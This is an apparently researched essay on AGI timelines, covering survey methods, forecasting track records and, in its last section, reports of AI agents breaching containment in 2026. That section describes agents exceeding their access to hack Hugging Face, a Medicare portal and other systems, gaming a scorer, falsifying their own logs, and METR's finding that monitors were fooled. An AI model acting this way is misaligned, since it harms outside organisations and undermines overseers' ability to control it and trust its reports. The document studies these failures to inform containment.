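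(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

and not 100%. A better reason to go higher than 25% is that the initial 4% came from a model that its makers now think was wrong. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Their own forecast of a SAR at some point in 2027 is also more cautious than the February median, so they evidently did not take the filtered result at face value.

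The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, and an error in either would move several dates at once. The labour method depends on staff reports of a kind METR considered very weak, and Davidson's model assumes that a software-only loop can keep growing, which is the main point in dispute. The authors also say that they published quickly because the subject is urgent and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

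The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may well be wrong, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the forecasters themselves want the industry to pause or slow down substantially. Suppose someone thinks TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no such slowdown, which is the middle of the group's range, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

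### How much the loop could change the dates

Ajeya Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, whose biological anchors appeared in the last section, now works at METR. She took no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the unredacted report.

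A forecast can become this short if it assumes that the pace of research keeps doubling. In the past 12 months, Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in two years. If the next two years' worth took six months, and the following two steps of the same size took three months and six weeks, the company would make another six years of progress in ten and a half months. Each further doubling requires the gain in research labour to outweigh both the rising difficulty of the research and the shortage of chips for experiments. So far there is evidence for one doubling, at one company.

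Slower compounding would affect near milestones much less than distant ones. In the last section, Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings away from a month-long time horizon, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 13 months. For a milestone 12 doublings away, the same change would cut the wait from 48 months to 29.

Dividing the time to the dates in the last section by 1.7 would count much of the same acceleration twice, because the four-month doubling time comes from recent models, which already benefited from AI help with research. Only a further increase in the speed-up would justify earlier dates.

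## Weigh the forecasts people make, and check their record

The dates so far came from measurements and models. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites collect people's own estimates of when general AI will arrive, and recent ones range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from who answers, how the organisers word the question, and how they combine the answers into one number. Forecasters' past accuracy also helps in judging their estimates, though their record is mostly on questions other than AGI.

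### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

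A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the 10% who replied put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 at 50% on average, while the other 90% would have said 35%. The average for everyone invited would then be 36.5%. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but nobody can check whether people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to answer. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Because company staff tend to expect faster progress, this would make the survey's forecast dates later.

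AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. It gives some respondents fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) becomes that likely. It gives others fixed years and asks for the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this kind can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

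AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose five respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 80%, 40%, 25% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2042 is the reported date, although none of the five put the chance at 50%. The median is 40%, so using medians would give a later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, uses medians and plots the middle half of the individual curves to show how much researchers disagree.

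The choice matters even more when the organisers average years. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 for the year in which a weaker form of HLMI would become 50% likely, and 170 replied. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean up. Both figures exclude people who answered "never".

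The largest framing effect in the AI Impacts surveys comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI (tasks) and 2116 for full automation of labour (occupations). In the latest edition the dates are 2042 and 2098, so the gap has shrunk from 69 years to 56. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps picturing a whole job, such as a surgeon's, brings to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not.

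Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The reanalysis found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the other, and it combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate. Quoting both dates would also be fair, and would show how unsettled most researchers are about the year.

The direction of change is more informative than either date. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. A change in the sample could explain part of the largest drop, in 2023, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the project went from two publication venues to six that year. But the date moved earlier again in 2024, with the same number of venues.

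The latest answers also predate the release of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews reached 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. About two thirds therefore put AGI's arrival in 2031 or earlier, yet 52% of the same group said it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll can't show how far the AI Impacts respondents have changed their views, because its sample is tiny and it asked about matching a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than HLMI.

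### The LEAP panel

LEAP's organisers survey the same people every month, so they can track changes in opinion and score the forecasts later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares the experts' views with the general public's. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. Its newest AGI forecasts come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

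The median answer was an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, by the panel's demanding definition. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It is easy to misquote this as "experts expect AGI in 2050". The chance of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it arrives this century at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes in the earlier half of those cases:

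0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This is approximate because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on the other. The chance of AGI reaches 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself misread another LEAP figure. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Critics pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, and *Introducing LEAP* now includes a correction.

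The two readings can differ widely. One expert might think there is a 20% chance that 95% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and an 80% chance that only 5% will. The expected share is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%. Another expert might be sure that 23% will choose it. Both give the same answer, but the second expert thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of being the panel's choice, because the top choice among three scenarios must get at least a third of the panel.

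### Metaculus

Members of Metaculus can change their forecasts at any time, and the site gives newer forecasts more weight when it combines them. Its dates therefore change within days of news, while the AI Impacts figures took almost two years to appear. On July 26, 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on such questions had fallen from about 50 years to about five.

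Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is near probably find questions about it more interesting. Forecasters also have less reason to be careful than on a question about next month, since they may wait many years for a score. Nobody can settle the question behind the 2028 date as written, so the median is partly a forecast of how lenient the judges will be.

### Company leaders and their staff

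Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also need to raise money and hire people who find their plans exciting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Such predictions seldom include a full definition or a probability. The "AGI 2027" forecast in the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, also leaves AGI undefined, so nobody can score it.

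In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with a survey from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Someone could consistently hold both views, because a shortage of chips for experiments could keep the growth rate from tripling even if a system could build its successor.

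The difference between insiders and outsiders extends to ordinary staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected that it could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of the second difference is reasonable, since much of Anthropic's work is programming. But people who expect AI to progress quickly are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, and the survey can't separate this effect from that of what staff learn on the job.

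### How the forecasts have turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd was also judging his own record, since he sits on the LEAP panel and wrote an influential 2025 article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
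| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd, well above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
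| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In a 2026 post about the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

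One cause was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Another cause was that benchmark scores don't rise in a straight line. On the example benchmarks used earlier to explain the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain of 14 index points a year would take a model from 2% to 25% in the first year and to 85% in the second. Someone who expected the first year's rise of 23 percentage points to repeat would predict 48%. FrontierMath scores rose in much the same way.

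Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the forecast was 60%. The post calls this fairly close, but it was written when the result stood at 66.3%. A later correction raised the result to 72.6%, so this forecast was also clearly too low.

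The two FrontierMath forecasts show how much the choice of forecasters matters. One group's median forecast was 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, forecast 32% for a year later. Some well-informed people got the same benchmark almost exactly right, so the claim that forecasters underestimated AI is too broad.

Older records don't show a constant bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which had asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated compute,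 publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. They did better than chance, though forecasts on AI were less accurate than Metaculus's average for all subjects.

The pattern has since partly changed, because AI revenue has also beaten most forecasts. But Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, so the forecast may be off by less than 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems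 with known answers and producing new ideas.

Company leaders mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the loudest claims and doesn't name who graded them, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders in general.

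Scoring a prediction as a hit or a miss also hides how late the predicted event came. The ledger lists Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said the share at his company was "pretty much 100%", according to Observer. Amodei was about right for Anthropic but too early for everyone else. Todd suggests that something leaders expect in six months usually takes six to 18 months. Applying the same multiple of one to three to a forecast of "AGI within five years" made in early 2025 would give a range of 2030 to 2040, but nobody has tested the rule over such long periods.

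### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI coming to automate its own development during 2027. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were later. A forecaster's most likely year and median date can be years apart. Someone who gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 8% to 2029 and 6% to 2030 has 2027 as the most likely year but doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The absence of AGI in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that the authors' probabilities were wrong.

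The scenario contains dated numbers, so the group behind it could measure how quickly events were following it. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group put progress at about two thirds of the scenario's pace and moved its expected date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Todd cites a later update from the group that puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. An event that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would happen in May 2029 at two thirds of the pace, and between April 2028 and March 2029 at 70–90%.

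Some measures have run ahead of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion that month. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings on Anthropic put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This lead is compatible with the earlier grades, because those average many measures, but the calculation rests on an estimate with a wide range. If AI is speeding up progress by 1.3 times instead of 1.7, the lead would shrink or disappear.

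Todd counts *AI 2027*, which many readers took as science fiction, among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its predictions were slightly too fast overall, while most others were too slow. However, its own authors did the main grading, and its most important predictions concern 2027 and later.

### Why a good record on benchmarks may not carry over

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities can be trusted. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is the nearest substitute, but it can mislead in either direction.

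Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs two abilities, solving checkable problems and running loosely defined projects, and expects the first in 2030 and the second in 2045. If the first arrives in 2026, that part of the forecast was four years too late, but the expected date for AGI is still 2045. LEAP's definition works the same way, because the slowest occupation sets the date. The forecaster should move the AGI date only if the early ability helps to produce the late one, for instance by speeding up AI research. People with short and long timelines disagree mainly about whether it does, and a mathematics benchmark can't settle that.

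The successes also aren't independent. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose quickly, as did METR's time horizon, when reinforcement learning on reasoning worked better than most people expected. A forecaster who predicted this would look good on all three, even if they predicted it for the wrong reasons and might do badly on the next question.

How much weight a successful forecaster deserves depends on whether the successes are independent evidence. Suppose you start with equal trust in a forecaster who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress, and the result on one benchmark was three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one. The odds move to 3 to 1, so the fast forecaster gets a weight of 75%. If three such results were independent, the odds would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and the weight would be 96%. If all three reflect the same development,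 the weight should stay close to 75%.

### Combining a fast forecast with a slow one

A reader can combine forecasts by choosing a date and taking a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities that AGI will exist by then. Averaging their median dates is worse because it ignores how sure each forecaster is. It would also mislead with LEAP's median of 2050, because that date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

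In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a faster forecast. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The slow forecast is LEAP's 40% by 2050, with an assumed straight-line rise from zero in mid-2026. In the next table, each date means the end of that year, and Alexander's figure for 2028 lies on a straight line between his figures for 2027 and 2034.

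| Weight on Alexander | AGI by 2028 | AGI by 2034 | AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (LEAP only) | 4% | 14% | 32% |
| 25% | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| 50% | 16% | 32% | 53% |
| 75% | 22% | 41% | 64% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Raising the weight on Alexander's forecast from 25% to 75% more than doubles the chance of AGI by 2028, but the chance of AGI by 2045 rises by only half. AGI becomes more likely than not in early 2044 with equal weights, and in spring 2039 with 75% on Alexander's forecast. None of these weights puts the chance of AGI by 2028 above 50%. That would require giving most of the weight to a much faster forecast, such as the AI Futures Project's from November.

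The straight line is a guess, and the panel's real curve could be lower at first. LEAP's definition is also stricter than Alexander's. He would presumably give lower numbers for it, so the mixtures in the table are probably too high by LEAP's standard.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's in November, also needs to be corrected for the chance of one. A question that simply asks when AGI will exist, like LEAP's, leaves each panelist to account for that chance. The AI Impacts surveys fall in between, since respondents may or may not count a deliberate slowdown as a disruption of science. Averaging the two kinds of forecast combines answers to different questions.

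Suppose a fast forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by some date if there is no slowdown, and a slow forecaster gives it 10% with everything taken into account. The simple average is 35%. Now suppose both see a 40% chance of a slowdown, and the fast forecaster thinks AGI would still have a 15% chance of arriving by that date if one happened. The fast forecaster's overall probability is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15% = 42%

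and the average with the slow forecaster's 10% is 26%.

The conversion also works the other way. If the slow forecaster thinks AGI would have only a 2% chance during a slowdown, the probability without one must be (10% − 0.4 × 2%) / 0.6, or about 15%. Averaging that with the other forecaster's 60% gives a combined forecast of 38% if nobody slows down, compared with 26% overall. The simple average of their original figures, 35%, is not a valid estimate of either probability.

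## Check whether AI agents stay within their limits

The claim about 2028 includes a secure transition, which forecasts of when general AI will arrive don't cover. The part of security with the most evidence so far is containment, which means keeping a system within the access it was given. Containment failed repeatedly in 2026, when agents from several companies got into the systems of outside organisations, mostly during tests.

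### How containment works

Operators combine four methods to contain an agent. They isolate it in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the outside or only a filtered one. They limit its permissions, meaning the files, accounts and tools it can use. They also log its actions, and people, usually helped by alarm software, watch for trouble and can stop the agent. Isolation and limited permissions help prevent a breach, while logs and human monitoring limit how long one lasts.

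A narrow system like AlphaGo needs little checking of this kind, but an agent needs more because it is of little use without access to files and tools. A more general agent can also finish a job in more ways, including ways its operators did not think to forbid. If it can't finish within its limits, it may try to get around them, because its training rewarded finished tasks. Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such unsanctioned actions "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

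Companies also run large numbers of agents, which makes rare failures likely. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap in its sandbox, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If the agents can exchange messages, once one finds the gap, all of them can use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that run the site. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August.

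The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model of about the same size. The internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the hacking.

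OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But the agents all shared an internal service for installing software, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% of them joined, though nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

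Many of the agents on the board had a task that was unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow the attack that the test required. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answer that would count as success, but they believed the scoring program would also read their records and reject an answer reached in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so much of their effort went into getting past a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place.

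Earlier accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. If METR's version is right, hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they were after the scorer.

METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They organised themselves, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, so a log that an agent can alter is poor evidence of its behaviour. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

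Three METR researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment and said its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI staff investigating an internal alarm about other activity found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI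 accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

OpenAI made the connection on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began and 55 days after the first internal warning. Around May 26, one of its teams had seen an agent use an earlier message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27 an alarm led staff to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. It shut the service down, closed the gaps it knew about, and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

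In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not know how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Better monitoring could probably have shortened the delay, but monitoring can fail too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and played a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An AI agent does much of its planning in text that monitors can read, so METR thought current models would find such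 sabotage very hard.

In the same report, METR judged that agents built on the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

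### The other incidents of 2026

Several companies traced their incidents to mistakes in how tests were set up. Anthropic's Claude models got into three organisations' systems because a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed this on July 30 and that the earliest test dated from April. Meta attributed the hacking of a third party's system by a model it was developing to a similar error by an outside testing company, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

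In an earlier incident at Meta, an in-house agent answered a technical question on a company forum without permission, and an employee followed its bad advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes the incident, which involved no hacking. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* names Google among the developers that have disclosed incidents, but gives no details of Google's. Press Trust of India reported the September 20 case, after which OpenAI paused work on its most capable models.

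| Case | Limit crossed | Who found or disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, in-house agent | Gave advice without permission; user data became visible to unauthorised staff | Meta confirmed it after a press report | Data exposed for over two hours |
| Anthropic, security tests | Entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Three to four months from the earliest test to disclosure |
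| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Read non-public files on an Australian government server | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days to discovery, 84 to notification |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Wrote about 17,000 posts on an outside website | Outside researchers | OpenAI acknowledged it the day after their report |
| Meta, outside test | Hacked a third party's system | Meta | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI | Disclosed within five days |
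| Several developers, India | Read business records, some with personal information | The developers, in internal reviews | Not stated |

The wiki row comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary framework will be enough.

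The Medicare case has the best-documented delay. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It read some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

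TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to June 18, OpenAI's discovery to August 11 and its notification of the government to September 10. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. (The access came on June 19 in Australian time, which makes the total 83 days.) OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. For comparison, organisations in India must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it.

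OpenAI emailed its notification to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. The government's own systems had never detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the official investigation will also examine this failure.

On October 15, the Indian government's cybersecurity team, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had reported agents reaching live Indian systems. None of the affected organisations had noticed the activity either, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*.

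If victims often don't notice and developers find cases months later, the known incidents are probably an incomplete and biased sample. The newsletter thezvi points out that some of OpenAI's models left their sandboxes to announce that they had finished a task, which is how people learned of the escapes. An agent that escaped for another reason might not have revealed itself. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report.

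### The UK's test: 10 runs in 122

Estimating how often agents exceed their limits also requires knowing how often they stay within them. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives both numbers. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

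Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard way to find the uncertainty in such a share is Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 4.5% to 14%.

The rate differed between models. AISI traced two of the actions to a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5.

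| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The formula assumes independent runs, but these were not entirely independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

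The 8% figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI is not yet certain when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people rather than a fictional scenario.

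The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, so the 8% doesn't measure how well isolation works. It does provide some evidence about detection. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and a general security alarm not designed to watch the test went off on July 28. AISI then ended every run within an hour. Its own systems were never attacked, but only a careful stranger stopped the malicious code.

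### Configuration errors or a growing tendency

These incidents can be read as configuration errors that better engineering will remove. The Anthropic and Meta cases fit this reading well. In India, the agents used exposed passwords and excessive permissions, and Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* reports that they did not necessarily have to defeat sophisticated defences. At OpenAI, many agents shared one login to the software service, and the company says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. CERT-In's advice to developers is also mostly ordinary engineering, such as blocking all network access that a task doesn't need and automatically stopping an agent if it touches an outside system.

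The alternative explanation is that agents tend to overstep their limits, and that this tendency grows with their capability. Configuration errors explain how the agents got out but not why they tried. The Medicare agent was answering an ordinary research question and had not been asked to hack anything. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. METR found that agents at all four companies routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, though it knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

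The evidence that AI agents tend to exceed their limits is therefore strong, but the evidence that this tendency grows with capability is weaker. OpenAI's internal model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it did much more of the hacking. This suggests that the aims and habits it learned from training in persistence and teamwork mattered at least as much as raw ability. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol in AISI's test could have a similar cause.

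Greater capability does make an existing tendency more dangerous, because more attempts succeed. A simple model multiplies the number of runs by three probabilities: that a sandbox has a gap, that the agent looks for one, and that it manages to use it. Suppose a company does 100,000 runs, 1% of sandboxes have a gap, 5% of agents look for one, and 10% of those succeed where a gap exists. It should expect

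100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

breaches. Better engineering that removes nine gaps in ten cuts this to 0.5. But if the next model looks for gaps twice as often and succeeds half the time, the company is back to 5. In July, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and its agents found another within three days, so engineering has to improve faster than the agents do.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A developer would give successive models the same solvable tasks in the same well-built sandbox, state the forbidden actions clearly, and count all attempts to get out, including failed ones. If poor configuration was the main cause, attempts should almost disappear. If there were none in 300 runs, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no attempts only 5% of the time (0.99^300). If attempts continued and became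 more common with each generation, that would favour the explanation that models have a growing tendency to try to get out. The developer would also have to compare models of similar ability with and without training in persistence, to separate the effects of capability and training.

Investigating past incidents could also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine what motives led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or review the results. AISI has said it intends to have METR review its incident, but the list of reviews that METR had published by October included neither AISI's case nor Anthropic's.

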